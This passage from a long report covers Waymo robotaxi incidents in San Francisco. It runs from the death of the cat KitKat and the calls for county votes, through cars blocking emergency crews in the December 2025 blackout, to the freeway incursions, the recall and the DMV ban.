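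These objections fairly describe many drivers, but a competent driver did not need to see the cat to avoid hitting it. Brigman was crouching at the front corner of the car, and a driver who saw her would have had good reason to lower the window and ask what she was doing. She could also have knocked on the window. KitKat's death was therefore probably avoidable, although the shop camera does not show exactly what a person in the driver's seat would have seen.

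It is less clear who was at fault. California law forbids drivers to pull out from a stop until it is reasonably safe, but no authority appears to have considered whether Waymo broke that rule. Some readers blamed Zeidan for letting a cat roam a busy street at night. He has since taken in a white kitten, Coco, who lives in the storeroom, and said "we're going to be more careful this time."

Changing Lanes considers several ways to prevent such deaths, including a sensor sweep before departure, a warning sound for anyone nearby, and a speed limit of about 5 km/h for the first three metres. It objects that a 15-second check at every pickup would block bicycle lanes and hold up buses. This is a good argument against making every car wait, but it is weaker against a rule that a car wait, or call remote staff, when somebody is crouching beside its wheel, since that must happen at very few pickups.

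At the end of November 2025, another Waymo in San Francisco hit a dog, which died. Waymo said the car had "made contact with a small, unleashed dog". Mentioning that the dog was unleashed drew attention to the owner's conduct, whereas the company had left Brigman out of its account of KitKat's death to avoid any hint of blame. A Waymo had also killed a small dog in the city in 2023. The company called that death "unavoidable" in its report to the DMV, according to Changing Lanes.

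### Fielder's call for county votes

Eight days after KitKat's death, Jackie Fielder, who represents the Mission on the Board of Supervisors, held a press conference outside Randa's Market. She announced a resolution urging the state to let voters in each county decide whether autonomous vehicles may operate there. Robotaxi companies in California do not need city or county approval, so a resolution could only ask the state to change the law.

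Calls for local control over robotaxis predated KitKat's death. In early 2024, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors endorsed Senate Bill 915, which would have required local governments to pass an ordinance before robotaxi services could operate in their jurisdictions. The bill's author, Senator Dave Cortese, withdrew it that year after an Assembly committee tried to gut it, according to KQED (2025). Critics had warned of a patchwork of conflicting local rules. Fielder argued that voting by county would reduce that problem, because California has hundreds of cities but only dozens of counties.

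The Teamsters, a union that represents many drivers, backed Fielder. Tony Delorio, who leads its Local 665, spoke at the press conference about children's safety and local control, but jobs were also part of the union's case. "Robots don't drink coffee. Robots don't eat lunch," he said, according to KALW (2025), and he asked what would happen to the city's streets once deliveries were automated as well. The union's interest in jobs does not make its safety argument wrong, but it helps explain why the union supported the power to keep robotaxis out. Zeidan, asked about the same proposal, said he would rather vote for more sensors under the car.

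None of the autonomous-vehicle experts Mission Local contacted supported the plan, not even those critical of Waymo. Cummings called county-by-county bans a "bureaucratic nightmare". She preferred to let counties request exclusion zones for special conditions, such as a high concentration of homeless encampments. Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant, also warned of a patchwork of county rules, according to Axios' *Beloved Mission cat's death sparks call for local robotaxi oversight*. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco supervisor calls for new robotaxi rules after neighborhood cat killed*, Banafa said the proposal would slow innovation and raise costs. The plan also would not give counties that voted to keep robotaxis any better information about what the vehicles had done.

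Fielder introduced the resolution on November 4, 2025, with three other sponsors. The four were two short of a majority on the 11-seat board. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Board of Supervisors Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that the board sent the resolution to the Government Audit and Oversight Committee, and list KitKat under "In Memoriams", along with two people. It is unclear whether the committee ever voted on the resolution.

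Its aim had not been met a year later, when other local politicians were still asking for the same thing. In January 2026, San Diego's transit board voted 12 to 1 to call for communities to have the right to vote on autonomous vehicles (Times of San Diego, 2026). The city council there unanimously urged the state to let cities decide (Voice of San Diego, *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo*, 2026). Local transport officials repeated the call in November (Murga, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*, 2026).

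### One cat and 43 people

Somebody put up a sign next to KitKat's shrine on 16th Street: "Waymo killed my toddler's favorite cat. Human drivers killed 42 people last year." The correct figure for 2024 was 43, including 24 pedestrians, according to The New York Times' *Waymo Was on a Roll in San Francisco* (2025). Waymos killed none of the 43. The city's animal control agency estimated that cars kill hundreds of animals there each year. When the newspaper asked in November, the agency's cooler held the bodies of 12 cats that cars had probably hit in recent weeks, none of which seemed to have had a shrine or any press coverage.

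Waymo's defenders thought the reaction to KitKat's death was absurd. *Jackie Fielder Exploits Tragedy for Politics, and Possibly Profits* (2025), by GrowSF, a political group with ties to the technology industry, accused Fielder of using the cat's death to serve the Teamsters. Mayor Daniel Lurie called Waymo "incredibly safe" when asked about KitKat in an interview.

The totals show that banning Waymo would save few of the city's animals, but human drivers cover far more miles, so the totals do not show that Waymos are better at avoiding animals. Suppose human drivers kill 300 animals a year and drive 99% of the miles in the city, while Waymos drive the other 1%. If Waymos were equally dangerous to animals, they would kill about three a year. Two deaths in the autumn of 2025 would be unremarkable at that rate, but they would not prove that the cars were safer. The city does not count animals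 killed by cars, so nobody can compare the actual rates.

Critics of Waymo mostly focused instead on candour and accountability. Fielder told The New York Times that a human driver can get out and apologise, and police can trace one who flees, but with a Waymo "there is no one to hold accountable". This is partly wrong, because Waymo was easy to identify and admitted that its car had killed KitKat, whereas the drivers who hit the 12 cats in the cooler will probably never be known. Drivers who kill a cat by accident also seldom face any penalty.

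The complaint about Waymo's candour is stronger, because the company had the best record of the event but gave a misleading account of it, which stood until a shopkeeper released his own footage. Waymo promised a donation to an animal charity but had not named the recipient when Mission Local asked. It also relies on the public to trust its descriptions of far more serious crashes, most of which are not filmed by a shop camera.

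There is also reason to pay more attention to one Waymo's mistake than to one driver's, because the same software runs in many cars. A weakness in one car is likely to exist in all of them, and a repair can reach them all. Changing Lanes considers the outcry disproportionate but notes that small children, wheelchair users and people who have fallen can also be low down beside a car. Zeidan made the same point to KQED: "That could have been a child in front."

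A human driver caused the January 2025 pileup, and the person who died in it did not become the focus of a comparable campaign over robotaxis. Nobody appears to have measured the coverage of the two deaths, so any comparison is rough. Still, headlines about the pileup emphasized a Waymo that had merely been hit, while KitKat's death brought a memorial, a resolution and at least two long articles in *The New York Times*. The pileup also killed a dog, so affection for animals cannot fully explain the difference. KitKat was already well known, and his death added to an existing argument about Waymo. Police also arrested a suspect in the pileup, whom prosecutors later charged. No such process existed for KitKat, so people argued about responsibility for his death mainly in the press.

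It is unclear whether the outcry changed many minds. GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) shows that support for driverless cars in the city rose from 44% in September 2023 to 67% in July 2025, but that poll came three months before KitKat died. His death has remained a reference point. *Self-Driving Car Runs Down Mother Duck Taking Care of Her Eggs* (Landymore, 2026) mentioned it after another company's car killed a duck in Austin, Texas. In October 2026 Elon Musk, whose company Tesla runs a competing robotaxi service, called Waymo's cars "pet destroyers" while promoting a Tesla update meant to detect animals at night (Price, 2026, *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars 'pet destroyers' as robotaxi rivals clash*).

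## Blocked emergency crews, the 2025 blackout and the freeway ban

### When a robotaxi stops in the way

A robotaxi that is unsure what to do will often stop. This may be the safest choice for its passengers, but the car can block the road. Emergency crews call it freezing when the car stays stopped when it should move. A fire engine can't always get past it on a narrow street, and there is no driver to wave out of the way. These stoppages don't appear in the crash figures because the car hits nothing.

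Moving the car can take several attempts. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the city's transport agency filed with the CPUC on behalf of its emergency services, sets out what firefighters do:

1. They walk up to the car and try to direct it with hand signals.
2. If that fails, they try to reach the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone.
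3. The company's staff try to move the car remotely.
4. If they can't, the company may release control of the car so that a firefighter can drive it away.

Dealing with robotaxis that get in the way takes firefighters away from the emergency. By August 2023, the San Francisco Fire Department had about 50 written reports of robotaxis interfering with its work. The total covers both Waymo and Cruise, so it is evidence of an early problem with robotaxis in general, not a measure of Waymo's own record.

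### The blackout of December 20, 2025

On a Saturday afternoon in December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city. Some Waymos stopped before intersections and others stopped in the middle, forcing drivers to swerve around them.

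The cars were designed to treat dark signals as four-way stops. But Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a company blog post published after the outage, explains that a car would sometimes request confirmation from remote assistance that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and wrote that they had worked in smaller outages. This time, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and they waited in the road for a response. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that poor connectivity kept cars stationary for longer.

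A single event could leave hundreds of cars needing help at the same time. Waymo said in March 2026 that it employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Even if all 70 had been on duty during the blackout and had handled only cars in the affected area, each would have been responsible for about 12.

Fire department records identify three cases in which a Waymo got in the way of a response:

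- **The substation fire.** The first crew arrived at 2:20 p.m. and found a Waymo blocking traffic. Firefighters had to move it to make room for the units behind them.
- **An ambulance near Seventh and Natoma streets.** Dispatchers sent it at 5:14 p.m., and a disabled Waymo stopped it on the way. City staff asked Waymo to move the car at 5:28 and called again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would arrive. The ambulance was 40 minutes late.
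- **A building fire in Chinatown.** The city sent robotaxi companies a message to avoid the area at 5:32 p.m. and another at 5:37. A Waymo still blocked Grant Avenue and held up a fire unit. At 5:53, a dispatcher was on hold with the company.

The city's filing documents the delay but does not give the condition of the patient waiting for the ambulance, so it does not show whether the delay caused medical harm.

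Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times that day and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Mary Ellen Carroll, the city's emergency management director, testified that Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's executives directly and got through "pretty immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco.

Waymo reported suspending its service at 5:55 p.m., but the city received the most reports of trouble between 6 and 8 p.m. because the suspension did not clear cars that were already stuck. By midnight, the city had logged 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved Waymos blocking public transit vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. SFMTA believes these counts are too low because staff were busy with the emergency.

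Waymo did not cause the outage, and it wrote that the dark traffic signals were the main cause of the gridlock. The city's transportation agency, SFMTA, partly agreed. It acknowledged that the effects of the stranded cars are hard to separate from those of the outage, and that most of the day's 3,978 emergency calls, about 40% more than usual, were unrelated to autonomous vehicles.

The blocked ambulance and the long waits on the phone are easier to attribute to Waymo, and were probably avoidable because the company had already had a warning. On June 8, 2025, during an earlier activation of the city's emergency operations centre, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the same hotline without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

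### How many cars stopped

KQED wrote that "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis" had stalled. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, published the same figure in its summary of a hearing on the blackout. The figure is hard to believe, since Waymo's whole Bay Area fleet was usually estimated at about 1,000 cars at the time.

Waymo told the CPUC that 829 of its cars had operated in the outage area between noon and 11 p.m., and that they had stopped for more than two minutes a total of 1,593 times. That is an average of nearly two stops per car, although some cars may have stopped many times and others not at all.

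Waymo also said that 96% of the stoppages ended when the car drove on by itself. The other 4%, or about 64 stoppages, is consistent with other counts of cars that people had to retrieve. SFCTA reported at least 63, and Waymo told KQED that its own roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 and emergency workers had moved two more.

The city disputes the last number because its crews documented at least four incidents in which they moved cars themselves. Carroll separately testified that police had helped clear Waymos from at least four intersections, but Futurism reported that this help included calling the company or a tow truck, so her figure may include cases in which officers did not move the cars themselves.

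In its defence, Waymo pointed out that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. This is good evidence that the software could often handle them, but the total might include crossings that went badly, such as a car blocking a lane for ten minutes before driving on.

Waymo was slow to release the less favorable numbers. In its December blog post, it said the backlog had caused delays "in some cases" but did not say how many. In January, the company still would not give the number of stalled cars or a timeline, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The 1,593 figure came out after the CPUC asked companies how stoppages had affected emergency services.

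Waymo volunteered that figure but claimed confidentiality for the detailed data it gave the CPUC, so the city does not know where the cars stopped or for how long. The 96% of stoppages that ended without a retrieval could include both a three-minute one on a quiet street and a 50-minute one outside a fire station. SFMTA asked the CPUC to reject such claims for stoppages on public roads, arguing that cities need the data to plan for earthquakes and other disasters.

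### "Default roadside assistance"

The city's Board of Supervisors examined the blackout at a committee hearing on March 2, 2026. Carroll complained that emergency workers were becoming "default roadside assistance" for Waymo. Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy fire chief, said crews could not always reach the company by phone, and that when they got through, its staff sometimes could not move the car.

Waymo largely accepted the complaint. Its representatives apologised and agreed that the company relied too much on emergency workers to remove its cars. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response programme, said Waymo took "full responsibility for the communication gaps". The company described several changes:

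- a software update that tells cars about a regional power cut, so that they cross dark intersections with less hesitation
- more training for the people who answer the emergency hotline, and a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first
- better staffing during major incidents

The software update is probably the most important of these because it should reduce the number of cars that need help. Extra staff would be useful too, but Cooper could not say how many Waymo had hired. He also would not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" messages directly into Waymo's software, which both the fire and emergency management departments had recommended. That change might have kept the car off Grant Avenue.

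Supervisor Bilal Mahmood objected that some of the remote operators work in the Philippines. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, replied that their location "had no implications" for what happened in the blackout. Waymo's account of the backlog supports Jain, since a queue of requests would have formed wherever the operators were. Supervisor Myrna Melgar made a stronger criticism, telling KQED that Waymo's support system was adequate "for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster.

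Complaints continued after the changes. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reports that disabled Waymos were probably partly to blame for heavy congestion in San Francisco on July 4, 2026. Mayor Lurie then asked state regulators for new rules on robotaxis during large events and emergencies. He also backed a federal bill by Representative Kevin Mullin that would require robotaxi companies to communicate better with emergency crews. Meanwhile, the state allowed Waymo to keep growing, and on August 14 the CPUC (2026) approved a filing on its expanded service.

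### Other cities and the 30-second rule

The day before the supervisors' hearing, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. Another 2026 case occurred at a gas explosion in Dallas. Such a delay may not harm anyone, depending on how badly the patient is hurt and whether another crew can get there first, but it is still a serious failure because the car cannot predict which delays will matter.

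Emergency officials have also told NHTSA of "backsliding", meaning that problems with the cars had returned after earlier improvement. If they are right, a fault that a company says it has fixed may return with a later software version or in a new situation. Testing the claim would require data on stoppages per mile over time, which cities do not have.

Since July 1, 2026, California has required companies such as Waymo to staff a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a human operator within 30 seconds. The requirement comes from Assembly Bill 1777, the 2024 law that also created notices of noncompliance. The longest call during the blackout lasted more than 50 minutes.

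The DMV's 2026 rules also let emergency officials send a company an electronic request to direct its cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. No more of the company's cars may enter during the incident, and a company whose cars break the rule may have its permit restricted or suspended, Sierra Daily News reported.

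These duties would have helped more in some of the blackout cases than in others. An order to avoid the area might have kept Waymos away from the Chinatown fire if the company had received it and acted on it in time, but a car that has already frozen may be unable to leave when ordered. Answering the phone within 30 seconds might not have helped in the ambulance case, because city staff had already asked Waymo to move the car by 5:28 p.m. and were still waiting for a field team 27 minutes later.

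### Driving into closed freeway lanes

On freeways, some Waymo cars kept going where they should have stopped or slowed down. The company began offering freeway trips in Los Angeles in November 2025. In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times, five of them on one day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes.

On May 18, 2026, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. A passenger, Elliot Slade, posted that week that a Waymo had sped up to highway speed among construction trucks while police chased it. "Genuinely thought we were about to die," Slade wrote (quoted in SFist, 2026). Waymo stopped freeway service again on May 19.

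In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems, all of those it had that could drive on freeways without a human. According to the company's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone. It also sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, so a car could steer away from one and into a closed lane.

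Waymo responded with a software update meant to help its cars recognise construction zones, give those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and slow down when they might be in one. It also expanded the role of remote assistance when a car enters a zone anyway. All the affected cars had the update by June 29.

The date freeway driving resumed is less clear. Waymo told NHTSA that it had begun to resume freeway operations on June 25, but it did not announce until the end of July that the service was returning to the public, starting in Phoenix. The earlier date may refer to driving without paying passengers.

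The repair did not fully work. On November 5, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280 in the city, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which officers hold back the traffic behind them. Video showed an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The June update had also improved how cars respond to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone, so it may not have applied to the traffic break.

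On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. The department found that the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly driven into zones where people were working, even after the earlier restrictions and repairs. The same day, Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in its other markets (Phoenix, Miami and Austin) but continued freeway tests with a trained specialist behind the wheel, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026).

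Waymo responded that the incidents on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions and called them "largely isolated incidents", Potter reported. The first claim appears to be true, and it fairly distinguishes these events from the crashes that have hurt people. The second is much weaker, because the recall report describes 13 incursions in April and May and mentions "other events", and the three cars in November bring the known total to at least 16. Construction workers behind cones depend on drivers to stay out, and a competent driver would normally have done so.

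Three known incursions in the months after the update may still be an improvement over seven in one day, but outsiders can't calculate the rate without knowing how many construction zones Waymo's cars passed safely. The DMV concluded that the danger remained after the update, and it didn't need a rate or an injury to do so. Its finding concerned how the whole fleet drove, whereas a police report or lawsuit usually concerns one crash. The sanction was limited, since Waymo could still carry passengers on ordinary streets, where it was providing more than half a million trips a week across the country.

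Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are meant to handle before they can return to California's freeways, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV will review the evidence and has set no date for a decision. The nationwide pause was still in place on November 20, when Anderson (2026) reported on it in *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S*. Neither Waymo nor the DMV appears to have announced a return to freeways by early December.
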